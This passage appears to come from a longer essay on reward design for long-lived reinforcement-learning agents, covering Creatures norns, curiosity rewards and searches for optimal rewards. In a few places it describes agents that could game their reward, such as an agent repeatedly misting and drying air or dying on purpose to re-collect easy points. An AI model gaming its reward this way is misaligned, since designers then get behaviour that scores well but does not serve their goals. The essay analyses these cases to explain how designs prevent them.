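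The cheese releases its hunger reducer, the norn's hunger falls and the reward chemical appears. This happens a moment after the action, so the brain needs a way to tell which connections led to the reward. A connection becomes sensitive to reward when it carries a signal into a decision cell that is firing, and the sensitivity then fades. The reward therefore mostly strengthens the link between "hungry, food, near me" and "push", but it also slightly strengthens the links behind whatever the norn did just before, even if that was only bouncing a ball. Punishment works the same way on a separate set of connections that discourage actions.

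Each connection has a fast weight and a slow weight. The fast weight jumps when reward arrives and then moves back towards the slow one, while the slow weight moves slowly towards the fast one. The table shows both after a single meal, assuming for illustration that at each update the fast weight closes 10 per cent of the gap between them and the slow weight closes 1 per cent.

| Time | Fast weight | Slow weight |
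|---|---|---|
| Just after the meal | 10 | 0 |
| 10 updates later | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| 40 updates later | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The norn is strongly inclined to push food again for a short while, but one meal leaves only a small lasting change. Ten well-spaced meals would bring both weights to about 9. Grand and colleagues wanted this especially for bad experiences. A norn that gets hurt should not repeat the action right away, since whatever tempted it is probably still there, but a single accident shouldn't make it avoid the action for life.

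The norn can also apply old lessons to new situations. If it meets an unfamiliar fruit, the cell for "hungry, food, near me" still fires, even though no cell yet represents that fruit. However, Zucconi notes that each cell can include only one drive, so no cell can represent being hungry and bored at once.

Norns are born with instincts, which are genes that reward or punish particular actions in particular situations. Zucconi counts 19 in the first generation. Eleven encourage obedience to the player's words, and others favour eating when hungry and resting when tired. The program applies them while the norn sleeps. The designers wrote the drives, the reactions and an instinct to eat, but they didn't script what a norn does from minute to minute. Grand writes in *About me* that none of the norns' behaviour was programmed in and that all of it emerged, which is fair only as a description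 of that minute-to-minute behaviour.

### What the rewards add up to

The following analysis adds up a norn's rewards over a lifetime, which Grand and colleagues don't do. It covers the simplest case, in which each unit of rising hunger brings one unit of punishment and each unit of relief brings one unit of reward. Hunger rises by one unit a minute, and a meal removes all of it.

| | Norn that eats when hunger reaches 20 | Norn that eats when hunger reaches 80 |
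|---|---|---|
| Punishment between meals | 20 | 80 |
| Reward from each meal | 20 | 80 |
| Net reward per cycle | 0 | 0 |
| Average hunger | 10 | 40 |

The two norns receive the same net reward, although one is four times as hungry as the other. The penalty for each rise in hunger cancels the reward for a later fall, so a norn's total reward over any period is its hunger at the start minus its hunger at the end. An agent that maximised its average reward would have no reason to prefer regular meals, or to eat at all once its hunger had reached the maximum.

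Discounting changes this. If hunger is D₀ now and D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on after each later step, the discounted return is

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The part after the minus sign is a weighted average of all future hunger, in which the near future counts most. An agent that starts with a hunger of 50 and then keeps it at 10 has a return of 40. If it keeps hunger at 40 instead, its return is 10. Discounting therefore gives the agent a reason to stay well fed, as well as keeping the sums finite. A designer who preferred average reward could get a similar result by penalising the level of hunger at every step instead of rewarding its fall. The agent that keeps its hunger at 10 would then average −10, and the one that keeps it at 40 would average −40.

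Norns don't calculate a return of either kind. Each dose of reward or punishment adjusts whichever connections are sensitive at the time. But the cancellation of reward by punishment still prevents one kind of cheating. A greenhouse agent that was rewarded whenever humidity fell, but not punished when it rose, could keep earning reward by repeatedly misting the plants and drying the air. If the punishment for the rise equals the reward for the fall, the agent gains nothing overall from this cycle.

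The protection depends on the reward for relieving a drive matching the punishment for raising it, and in *Creatures* the genes set these two amounts separately. In the normal reaction for cold, as one player published it, three units of relief use up three units of coldness and produce one unit of reward. If three units of cooling had produced less than one unit of punishment, a norn could have gained net reward by repeatedly walking into the cold and back. A drive removes the need to invent new goals for the agent, but its designer still has to choose many numbers. The designers of *Creatures* also had to decide how much relief from hunger should count against extra tiredness, and so on across all 13 drives.

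*A brief primer on the difference between albians and phantasians* describes how Grand's current project, Phantasia, has slightly fewer drives. It keeps a similar chemistry but no longer treats loneliness and overcrowding as separate drives.

### Habits and goals

Psychologists who study animal behaviour distinguish goal-directed actions from habits. In *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour* (2009), de Wit and Dickinson define goal-directed action by a belief and a desire. The animal must know that the action brings about the outcome, and it must currently want that outcome. With a habit, the situation triggers the action because the action has worked there before, whether or not the animal has that belief or desire.

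By the test for desire, a norn's actions are habits, even though it learns to eat when hungry and not when full. Hunger is one of the inputs that trigger the action, much like the sight of the cheese. The connections record how well pushing has turned out in that situation, but not what pushing leads to, so the norn has nothing that corresponds to the belief the test requires.

Psychologists test whether an animal acts in order to get an outcome by changing the outcome's value. They might train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unpleasant to it somewhere else. If the rat was pressing to get the food, it should press less when it returns to the lever, even before tasting the food there again. If cheese became poisonous in *Creatures*, a norn would keep pushing it until eating it had caused pain often enough to alter the norn's neural connections. This is a prediction from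 the design, and Grand and colleagues report no such test.

The norn has a top-level reward but doesn't aim at it, which Turner suggested could also be true of trained systems in general. Because it relies on habit, it can't work out that tampering with its own chemistry would bring reward, although it would repeat an accident that happened to release some. This is an advantage in a long-running agent, but habit also makes the agent slow to adapt. A greenhouse agent built this way would keep watering as usual after a fungus had made damp soil dangerous, and would change only after a run of bad results.

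### When the reward itself mutates

A norn inherits its reward system. In the original game, about 320 interacting genes specified the brain, the chemicals and how those chemicals reacted with each other. Offspring received a mixture of their parents' genes with occasional random changes, so evolution could alter what a norn found rewarding, for better or worse.

In 2021, a player examined the genes of several newly hatched norns and described the mutations. In one called Grelod, a mutation had changed one product of the reaction that should have turned relief from cold into reward, so it produced punishment instead. Warming up would still make Grelod less cold, but each time it would also make her brain less inclined to repeat whatever had warmed her.

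Her relative Halla had a gene for feeling crowded that responded to the level of light instead of the number of norns nearby. The player expected her to feel crowded in bright places and to prefer the dark. If so, her learning would work properly, but she would learn to avoid light rather than crowds. A greenhouse controller would have the same problem if someone wired the light sensor to the humidity input.

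Both predictions come from reading the norns' genes rather than from watching norns over time. They are credible because the reactions are explicit, but a norn's other drives, or a player who carries it somewhere warm, could change the outcome.

### One Hour Stupidity Syndrome

Grand and colleagues reported that the first norns' behaviour was stable and "surprisingly free" of endless loops or permanent collapse. The norns in the sequel, *Creatures 2*, were much more elaborate. According to Creatures Wiki, the original *Creatures 2* norn had 771 genes, though nearly half of them controlled poses and appearance. The developer, Cyberlife, contracted a member of the player community to design the genome, and another geneticist finished it.

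Many players soon complained that their norns deteriorated. Creatures Wiki's *One Hour Stupidity Syndrome* describes norns that behaved normally for about an hour, then began walking into walls and forgetting how to eat and sleep. Lis Morris, a player who edited norn genomes, blamed the reward and punishment chemicals. In her account, the norns' actions produced too much of both, and the surplus built up in the brain. A norn then received constant reward, whatever it did, so "any decision was valid in any situation".

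An invented example shows how this could happen so late. Suppose two norns each release one unit of reward chemical every ten seconds during ordinary activity. In the same time, the first norn's body clears 5 per cent of the chemical present, so the level settles at about 20 units. The second norn's body clears only 0.5 per cent, so the level climbs towards 200, reaching about 52 after ten minutes and 167 after an hour. A meal that releases another 20 units would double the level in the first norn, but after an hour it would raise the level in the second by only 12 per cent. A tester who watched each norn for ten minutes might well miss the problem.

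On this account, the syndrome resembles the problem that Naik and colleagues caused in their queue task by adding a constant to every reward. Centering the rewards fixed that problem, but a norn has no comparable mechanism. Its body has to clear the old reward before the next one arrives, so the clearance rate must be right for the norn's whole life, not just the first few minutes.

Other players had different explanations. Chris Double thought the problem was poor attention, since a norn couldn't ignore a bouncing ball to go and eat some cheese. A player called LummoxJR thought the region that stores combinations of inputs was too small for the number of inputs it received. The one-hour delay fits Morris's explanation well, and could also fit LummoxJR's if the region gradually filled up. It fits Double's less well, because a norn with poor attention should struggle from birth. Poor attention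 could still make any other fault worse.

Cyberlife released an official update, but according to Creatures Wiki it did not satisfy players who complained of the syndrome and of lack of sleep. In statements on the wiki, a former Cyberlife employee and the company's Toby Simpson discuss a dispute over payment and who had copied whose genes, but give no cause for the syndrome. The diagnosis of excess reward is therefore based on the players' work.

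Morris and Double combined their ideas in a breed called the Canny Norns, and LummoxJR released another breed, Nova Subterra. According to the wiki, all the replacement genomes it describes solved the problem. We can't tell from this which explanation was right, because these breeds changed both the brain and its chemistry, and their makers fixed other complaints at the same time. Players also chose which norns to keep, feed and write about. To separate the explanations, someone would have to take groups of otherwise identical norns, change only the clearance rate, the attention wiring or the size of the storage region in each group, leave them alone for several hours, and count how many were still eating at the end.

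## Experiments with curiosity as a reward

Boredom was one of the drives in *Creatures*, and the designers had to decide which events raised or relieved it. With a curiosity reward, such as one for errors in the agent's predictions, designers don't have to choose these events, and they can use the same formula in a maze, a video game or a greenhouse. This kind of reward becomes a problem for an agent meant to run for years once its surroundings are no longer new.

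### Four formulas

Suppose the greenhouse agent can open a vent, which always lowers humidity by 8 points, or look at a broken meter, which shows 0 or 8 at random. A model inside the agent predicts what the agent will observe.

The simplest curiosity reward is prediction error, usually the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. At first the model forecasts no change in humidity and is wrong by 8, so the agent earns 64 for opening the vent. If the model closes half the remaining gap after each visit, the next rewards are 16, 4 and 1. The best forecast for the meter is 4, which is always wrong by 4, so the agent earns 16 every time it looks. From the third visit on, the agent earns more by watching the meter than by opening the vent. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem, after an imagined agent that never stops watching a screen of static.

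A reward for learning progress depends on how much the prediction error falls, rather than on how large it is. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed it in 1991, and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan later developed it. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, approximates it as the model's error before an update minus its error afterwards. The reward for the first visit to the vent is 64 − 16 = 48, and the rewards for the next two are 12 and 3. The reward for the meter is 0 on average, because more data can't improve the forecast.

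A visit-count reward depends only on how many times the agent has visited a state. One common version is 1/√n for the nth visit, which falls from 1 to 0.1 over the first hundred visits.

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes a curiosity reward that does not require forecasting. A neural network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers. A second network learns to reproduce those numbers for the observations the agent has had. The reward is the squared difference between the two outputs. Both networks receive the meter's reading as input, so the second does not have to predict the next reading.

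The table compares the four. For random network distillation, the fixed network is assumed to output 3 for the open vent, and the second network is assumed to start at 0 and halve the gap at each visit.

| Reward | Vent, 1st visit | Vent, 5th visit | Broken meter, 1,000th look | Screen of static, 1,000th look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 64 | 0.25 | 16 | High |
| Learning progress | 48 | 0.19 | About 0 | About 0 |
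| Visit count | 1 | 0.45 | About 0.04 | 1 |
| Random network distillation | 9 | 0.04 | About 0 | Above 0 |

All four rewards fade for the vent because the agent can learn it completely. Static is harder than the meter because every frame is new. A program that counts each frame as a separate state records a first visit every time, and the second network has never trained on the exact frame it receives.

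Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too little data, random outcomes, a model that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and training that fails to find the best model. Only errors caused by too little data indicate something worth exploring. Their method removes errors from random outcomes because the fixed network always gives the same output for the same input. It removes errors from inadequate models because the network that predicts this output can have a similar design.

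### Fifty-four environments without a task reward

In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), an agent whose only reward was prediction error made significant progress in the first level of Super Mario Bros. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues ran this kind of agent in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two simulated robot tasks, a two-player version of Pong and two mazes. They used the game scores only to evaluate the agents.

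The agents predicted a compressed description of the next frame, because predicting raw pixels worked badly in every environment. One description came from a network with fixed random weights. Another came from a network that learned to identify which action had led from one frame to the next, so it tended to keep information about what the agent could control. Agents using the learned description outscored a randomly acting agent in 75 per cent of the Atari games, compared with 70 per cent for those using the random one. In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels.

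Burda and colleagues also removed the signal that tells an agent a game has ended, because it can leak information about the task. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough to produce high scores. A curiosity reward based on squared error is never negative, so an agent that stopped collecting it at death might learn to survive for the same reason, regardless of what it found interesting. Adding a constant to every reward in a task that can end has the same effect.

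Without a signal marking the end of a game, death only took the agents back to the start. They still learned to avoid dying, because they had seen the start so often that they could predict it well and got little reward there. In Breakout, each hit left a more complicated pattern of bricks, so curious agents were rewarded for play that also scored points. When curious agents controlled both sides in Pong, their rallies became so long that they broke the emulator.

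Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works well in games partly because game designers arrange for new sights to appear as the player makes progress. In some games, though, the curious agent did worse than random play. The researchers specified no task in the reward, but they relied on environments where other people had already connected novelty to success. Nobody has set up a greenhouse so that novelty coincides with ripe tomatoes.

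The researchers tested the noisy-television problem in a maze of nine rooms with a reward of 1 at the far end. An agent without curiosity never found the goal, while agents rewarded for both curiosity and reaching the goal usually learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a television to the maze and an action that changed the channel at random, learning slowed drastically. Some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently in the end, since they also had the task reward.

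### Montezuma's Revenge and curiosity across deaths

Random network distillation had its best-known success in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player has to collect keys and avoid deadly obstacles. Rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even in perfect play. The agent of Burda and colleagues averaged 8,152 points when trained with both the game's points and the curiosity reward. The same learning algorithm averaged 2,497 without the curiosity reward, and human players averaged 4,753.

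An otherwise similar agent that earned curiosity reward for forecasting errors averaged only 400. It ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game program sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, so an agent at a doorway couldn't predict which room it would be in next. The doorway had the same effect on the agent as a television, though nobody had put one in the game.

The researchers let the curiosity return continue after a game over. Suppose a difficult jump succeeds once in ten attempts and opens rooms worth 50 in curiosity reward, while exploring safely is worth 10. If death ends the return, the jump is worth only 5 on average, so the agent should play safe. If the return continues, an agent that fails the jump can still explore safely for 10, but loses 3 by replaying the opening, which leaves 7. The jump is then worth 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 7 = 11.3, so the agent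 should try it. These figures are illustrative, but in the experiments, agents with no game reward did find more rooms when their curiosity return continued across deaths. In one run, the agent found 21 of the first level's 24 rooms.

The return from curiosity continued across deaths, but the return from points ended at each death. Otherwise, an agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat. The agent therefore estimated the two returns separately and added the estimates. The researchers found that a discount factor of 0.999 for points and 0.99 for curiosity worked better than 0.999 for both. The designers wrote no goal for the curiosity reward, but they still chose its formula, its time horizon and its weight relative to points.

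The method handled short-term exploration better than long-term planning. The first level has four keys and six doors, and its last room is behind two locked doors. To save two keys for that room, the agent has to leave easier doors closed and give up the immediate points for opening them. The curiosity reward was not enough to make it do this, and it only occasionally completed the level.

After collecting the points it could get reliably, the agent often kept jumping over a moving skull, passing between laser gates, and stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suspect that these dangerous situations kept earning curiosity reward because they stayed rare in the agent's experience.

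### Paying for progress instead of surprise

Rewarding learning progress avoids rewarding noise in principle, but researchers found in 2018 that learning progress took a lot of computation to measure in large environments. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) presents a method that needs less computation. One network predicts the next observation, and a second learns to estimate how large the first one's errors were before its latest update. The reward is this estimated error minus the current error, with both on a logarithmic scale.

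The second network matters because a single noisy observation can make an improved model look worse, and averaging over past errors removes much of this effect. Hou and colleagues proved that, if the noise is Gaussian and independent from step to step, an idealised version of the reward is zero when the model has learned nothing. Under a further condition, this reward is zero only when the model has learned nothing.

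In the vent example, each visit cuts the squared error to a quarter, so its logarithm falls by 1.4 every time, and the reward would not fade while the model kept improving at that rate. But a real network eventually stops improving, and in a test with handwritten digits, the reward reached zero after about 150 steps both for a digit that stayed the same and for one that changed at random.

Hou and colleagues then tried a version of Mountain Car, in which an agent drives a car in a valley. They counted how many of 100 regions of position and speed each agent visited, first without noise and then with an extra action that could replace the observation with random numbers.

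| Curiosity reward | Regions visited without noise | Regions visited with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several forecasting models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Forecasting errors in features the agent controls | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Noise hurt the learning-progress agent the least, but it explored less than several other agents when there was no noise. These results are averages of only five runs. In a three-dimensional maze, it visited the most places when a wall showed static or when an idle action replaced the view with a random photograph. Another method did slightly better in the maze without noise.

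In Montezuma's Revenge, the learning-progress agent began to earn meaningful scores within 20 million steps, compared with about 50 million for random network distillation. Its curiosity reward decayed as rooms became familiar, then spiked when it entered a new region. This pattern would suit a greenhouse agent better than a curiosity reward that never fades, because the agent's curiosity could fade during an ordinary season and return with a new crop or an unfamiliar disease.

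### Comparing curious agents with people

*Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (Matusch, Ba and Hafner, 2020) compared agents with human players as well as by game score, because game scores aren't an obvious measure of good exploration. The study ran seven agents in each of three Atari games and five in Minecraft, for a total of 26 pairings of agent and environment. The Atari agents included one that sought a high score, two kinds of curious agent, each with and without game rewards, one that acted at random and one that did nothing.

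The researchers calculated three intrinsic objectives from more than 2 billion recorded steps. Input entropy is high when an agent sees many different images about equally often. Information gain measures how much the agent's experience reveals about the rules of the environment. Empowerment measures how much its actions influence what it observes. To calculate human similarity, the researchers shrank each image to an 8-by-8 grid with four shades of grey, then divided the number of distinct images that both a person and the agent encountered by the number that at least one of them encountered.

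| Objective | Correlation with human similarity | Correlation with task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Input entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |

Task reward had a correlation of 0.67 with human similarity, lower than two of the three intrinsic objectives. But the researchers calculated these objectives afterwards and didn't train agents to maximise them. The agents that did nothing also scored lowest on every objective, which raises all the correlations. The overlap with people was small, at most about 3.5 per cent in Breakout and 0.4 per cent in Seaquest, partly because the human recordings were much shorter. Matusch and colleagues also say they don't know what instructions the players received.

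In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) had 24 adults and 26 children play Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes without a stated goal or visible score. They also trained two kinds of curiosity-driven agent for a million steps each. Adults explored better than both kinds of agent on every measure, and the agents needed over 100 times as many interactions to reach similar performance.

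An agent with a hand-written reward for staying healthy and unlocking achievements also beat the curious agents on most measures, which isn't surprising because most of the measures counted achievements too. The result still shows that neither curiosity reward was a good substitute for knowing what mattered in the game. One of the curious agents was rewarded for visiting diverse states, yet it visited a less diverse set of states than the other trained agents by the researchers' own measure.

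People with higher entropy and empowerment made more progress, but information gain was not related to progress. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that a player can gain information by trying every button everywhere, although most of those actions have no effect. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. They conclude that entropy may be the more useful reward early on and empowerment later. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) combined information gain with empowerment, by adding or multiplying them, partly because an agent needs an accurate model of its environment to calculate its influence. In those experiments, information gain also produced more thorough exploration than a novelty reward.

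### Agents that set their own practice goals

Some agents choose their own goals to practise. Colas, Karch, Sigaud and Oudeyer call these agents "autotelic", from the Greek words for self and goal, in their 2022 survey. Such an agent might pick "bring humidity to 60 per cent", attempt it and give itself a reward if it succeeds. A single policy takes the current goal as an extra input, so practice at one goal can help with others.

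The agent can use learning progress to choose what to practise. Suppose that over its last hundred attempts at 60 per cent humidity, its success rate rose from 20 to 50 per cent. At 70 per cent humidity it always succeeds, and at 95 per cent it always fails. If it favours progress, it will practise at 60 per cent humidity until it stops improving, then move on. Carmack's bored game-player would switch games for much the same reason.

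In this example, the agent chooses the goal of 60 per cent humidity, but the designer writes the range of possible goals, the test for success and the rule that favours progress. If every possible goal is a humidity level, the agent will never set itself the goal of healthy roots. A designer could let the agent invent goals in words, but the agent would still need a way to tell whether it had achieved them.

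*Diversity Is All You Need*, a 2018 method that Belikov analyses, leaves even more to the agent. A program gives the agent a random label at the start of each episode, and the agent earns reward when a second network can predict that label from the states the agent visits. With eight equally likely labels, the agent earns the natural logarithm of 8, about 2.1, for a state that identifies the label, and 0 for a state that reveals nothing about it. Over time, the agent learns a recognisable skill for each label without anyone having described those skills in advance.

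An agent can learn skills that are recognisable but useless. In Belikov's example, an agent that starts at the centre of a disc can divide it into slices, one per label, and earn full reward without going far from the centre. Similarly, a robot could learn to wave its arms in eight distinctive patterns. The reward also does not specify when to use each skill or how to combine them, so the agent needs another criterion to put its skills to use.

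Some evidence suggests that stating goals helps people explore. Lidayan and colleagues recorded what children said to themselves while playing. Among the ten who spoke enough to analyse, those who mentioned goals more often unlocked more achievements per game (correlation 0.8). The researchers call this result preliminary, and with so few children it can't show whether naming goals helped them play or better players had more goals to name.

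### Curiosity over long runs

The agents in these experiments get a lot of experience, but never in one long, unbroken stretch of play. A standard run in the Montezuma's Revenge study used 1.97 billion frames, more than a year of play at 60 frames per second, split across 128 copies of the game. Each copy ran for about three days of game time and restarted after every game over.

In those runs, curiosity was better at finding useful behaviour than at maintaining it. Agents with no game reward scored best during their first few interactions with objects. Burda and colleagues explain that the agents' scores didn't stay high because they had no incentive to continue once these interactions became repetitive. When agents were also rewarded for scoring points, that reward could sustain the behaviour curiosity had helped them discover.

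Good greenhouse management keeps the climate stable and therefore easy to predict, so an agent rewarded only for curiosity would have the least reason to continue when it was doing its job well. A recurring reward for profit or crop health could keep it working, and a smaller curiosity reward could encourage it to experiment. The evidence supports this combination, though someone has to decide how much profit an experiment may cost.

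An agent that ignores noise may still stop exploring. In his September 2026 research agenda, Belikov describes agents "camping on a toy", or staying with an object that offers many outcomes they can control. If an agent on an open floor can move to any of four places, its empowerment is 2 bits. At a control panel that it can switch directly to any of 16 settings, its empowerment is 4 bits. An agent that maximises empowerment may stay at the panel indefinitely, even though it learns nothing new and its choices serve no purpose.

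Belikov thinks the agent's reward probably can't solve this and proposes changing the environment. In his planned predator-and-prey world, every action uses energy. As energy runs low, the agent loses control because its movements become weaker and more random. Food restores energy but gives no direct reward. Unlike a norn, which earned reward when eating reduced its hunger, this agent would have to discover that eating lets it keep acting effectively.

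The agenda proposes tests with a controllable toy, a noisy television, a communication channel and prey that tries to escape. It also proposes switching off the effect of energy on movement, to see whether scarcity causes any change in behaviour. It reports no results from this world. Even if the agent learns to leave the toy for food, it could return to the same toy after every meal. Belikov acknowledges that agents can exhaust or exploit a fixed intrinsic reward, and suggests that continued development needs a growing supply of challenges, perhaps from competing agents or newly generated environments. The designer would then have to build a world that keeps producing new problems, and the curiosity reward would not ensure that those problems were worth solving.

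## Experiments in which a search finds the reward

A curiosity reward can keep an agent exploring without making its discoveries useful. In the greenhouse, one alternative was for the designer to set only a test, lifetime profit, and let a search find the reward that leads to the highest profit.

### A search around a learner

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave this idea a precise form, now known as the optimal reward problem. It starts with a learning agent, a set of candidate reward functions, a range of environments the agent might be placed in, and a fitness function that gives each complete lifetime one score. Fitness is the outer criterion, but the agent doesn't have to receive it as a reward.

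The problem consists of two nested optimisations. In the inner one, an agent with reward function r learns to earn as much of r as it can. This produces a lifetime history h, which includes every mistake the agent made while learning. The outer one looks for the reward function whose histories have the highest average fitness:

r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here F is the fitness function, and the average E covers the range of environments and the chance events within each lifetime.

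One candidate rewards the agent with its fitness as it accrues. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if the set includes this candidate, the optimal reward can't lead to lower average fitness than this one does. This holds only for the environments and lifetimes in the average, and it doesn't help if the fitness function measures the wrong thing.

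In the comparison with evolution, fitness is reproductive success, natural selection is the outer search, and learning within an animal's life is the inner one. An animal that finds eating and play rewarding doesn't have to know that they lead to descendants. Children explore soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring leads to food. Singh and colleagues conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in degree. Sex is more directly related to reproductive success than childhood play is, but neither is reproductive success itself.

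Their experiments copy the structure of evolution but not its process, since they tested candidates one after another, without inheritance, and wrote the fitness function themselves. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) comes closer to biology by simulating births and deaths. Too much food stopped evolution, presumably because agents with poor rewards also survived. When food was scarcer or moved periodically, smaller rewards for movement evolved. The designers of such a world affect which rewards evolve by deciding how hard it is to survive, though they don't have to score lifetimes.

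### Food, water and a penalty for thirst

In the hungry-thirsty experiment of Singh and colleagues, an agent lives for 75,000 steps, without resets, on a 6-by-6 grid that walls divide into four connected areas. Food is in one corner and water in another, and these corners change from one lifetime to the next. Eating removes hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but the agent can't eat while it is thirsty. After a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 1 in 10 at each step.

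Each candidate reward function consisted of four numbers between −1 and 1, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The researchers tested 3,240 of them on Q-learning agents with a discount factor of 0.99. The table shows the one that performed best.

| Agent's condition | Fitness per step | Winning reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
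| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The winning reward penalises thirst, which is not part of the fitness measure. A hungry agent loses an extra 0.04 per step while it is thirsty, so drinking brings an immediate benefit. Without the penalty, the agent would have to learn the value of a drink from a meal it eats many steps later.

Every candidate that beat the best fitness-based reward penalised thirst, but performance peaked sharply at a penalty of 0.04. Under some other candidates, agents were thirsty much less of the time but didn't eat often enough. With a penalty of 0.4, for example, a step without thirst would be worth nearly as much as a meal with a reward of 0.5.

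The winning reward stayed ahead of the fitness-based rewards throughout the 75,000 steps. Singh and colleagues show the margin only in a plot, but they report that it is highly statistically significant. The best fitness-based reward could assign any value to hunger and any other value to its absence. A simpler version, which had to give 0 for hunger, did very poorly, probably because the agents began with value estimates close to 0. If hunger gives a slightly negative reward, each action the agent tries turns out worse than its estimate, so the agent moves on to actions it hasn't tried.

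The search found a reward that suits every world in the experiment, since water is always necessary. Each agent still had to learn where the water was in its own world. The researchers set the outer criterion when they chose to count meals. If they had counted drinks instead, the same search would have favoured rewards that kept agents at the water.

### Opening boxes before there is food

In another experiment, the food was prey kept in two boxes. An agent had to open a box and eat the prey on the next step, before it escaped. In one version, each lifetime lasted 20,000 steps, but the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000.

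The researchers tested 54,000 reward functions. The best one for this version usually gave a hungry agent −0.05 per step, but only −0.01 when a box was half-open. Agents with this reward therefore learned to open boxes while the boxes were still empty, and could eat as soon as food appeared. Agents with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn at that point that opening boxes led to food.

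An observer might describe the early box-opening as play. The search could favour a reward for opening boxes only because it measured fitness over whole lifetimes. If it had stopped measuring at step 10,000, every candidate would have had a fitness of 0.

### Why a limited learner needs a different reward

A designer's objective can be a poor reward for an agent with limited time, memory or foresight. Singh and colleagues showed this with a simulated bird in a world of three dead-end corridors. A worm is at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can't see a worm until reaching it, and its model of the world doesn't record where it has already looked. The model also predicts food where the bird has eaten before.

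When rewarded only for eating, the bird averaged about 1 worm in 10,000 steps, because it usually got stuck. A bird that moved at random averaged 61 worms, and a bird with the best reward found by the search averaged 409. This reward gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to a bonus for actions the bird hadn't taken recently in the same situation. The bonus is 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action there. It is 0 for an immediate repeat and 0.9 after ten steps.

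The designer in this experiment wants only worms, but most of the weight is on something other than worms. The bonus also suits a long-running agent better than a visit-count reward does, because it recovers whenever the bird goes elsewhere and so can keep the bird searching for its whole life.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, compared this bird with one that could remember which corridors it had checked. In runs of 200,000 steps, the bird with the reward found by search ate about 65 per cent as many worms as the bird with memory, so the reward made up for much, but not all, of the missing memory.

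They also let the bird see the worm and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. With no planning, the bird acted randomly whatever its reward. Eight steps were always enough to reach the food, and with eight or more, no other reward could beat the designer's own. In between, a reward found by search helped considerably, in some cases by at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

### When the agent outlives the search

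A short life is another limitation. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) reports that an earlier study, which searched for rewards with genetic programming, listed three settings where such searches should help: short lifetimes, varied environments and changing environments.

Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, examined how lifespan affects the best reward for an agent that can eat worms or use them as bait. The designer values a fish at 1 and a worm at 0.04. Eating worms is easy to learn, but to catch a fish, the agent has to carry a worm around barriers to another corner without eating it. Sorg searched for the best reward separately for each lifespan, from 1,000 to 50,000 steps.

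| Length of life | Best reward found | Main source of the designer's score |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 12,000 steps | Small reward for worms, none for fish | Worms |
| About 12,000 to 25,000 steps | Large reward for worms, large penalty for fish | Worms |
| 26,000 steps or more | Large reward for fish, large penalty for worms | Fish |

For lifetimes in the middle range, the agent has time to learn to fish but not enough time afterwards to benefit. The best reward therefore penalises eating fish, even though the designer values fish 25 times as much as the other food. If an agent with this reward lived for 50,000 steps, it would go on avoiding fish long after fishing had become worthwhile. The designer's values also worked badly for a limited learner. Even after Sorg added the most helpful constant to them, agents switched to fishing only when their lifetimes were at least about 40,000 steps.

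This is a serious problem for an agent meant to run for years, because a search has to test each candidate reward over many lifetimes. A greenhouse company could simulate thousands of seasons with much less computation than thousands of decades. But scoring candidates on single seasons would leave out lasting effects on the soil, just as a seasonal reward does.

Shaping rewards are extra rewards designed to leave the best policy unchanged, and their influence disappears as the agent learns. They can't keep misdirecting an agent that eventually learns the best policy, but they also can't give the bird the permanent push to explore that it needs. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists no theorem guaranteeing that a 2020 method, which searches for the weights of extra rewards, leaves the best policy unchanged.

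The designer could also keep searching during the agent's life. Sorg developed an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the reward in the direction expected to improve the designer's score. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) describes an agent that designs its own reward signals as it learns, without an expert. In Devidze's experiments, the original task reward, which the agent cannot change, is still the designer's measure of how well the agent performs.

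### Rewards learned over many lifetimes

Testing every candidate is feasible when a reward consists of a few numbers, but not when it is a neural network. Zheng and colleagues instead calculate how a small change to the reward network would alter the agent's policy updates, and how the altered policy would affect the task reward the agent collects later. They then adjust the reward network to raise the total task reward. Tracing these effects through the agent's whole lifetime would take too much computation, so they trace a limited number of updates and train a second network to estimate the task reward from the rest of the lifetime.

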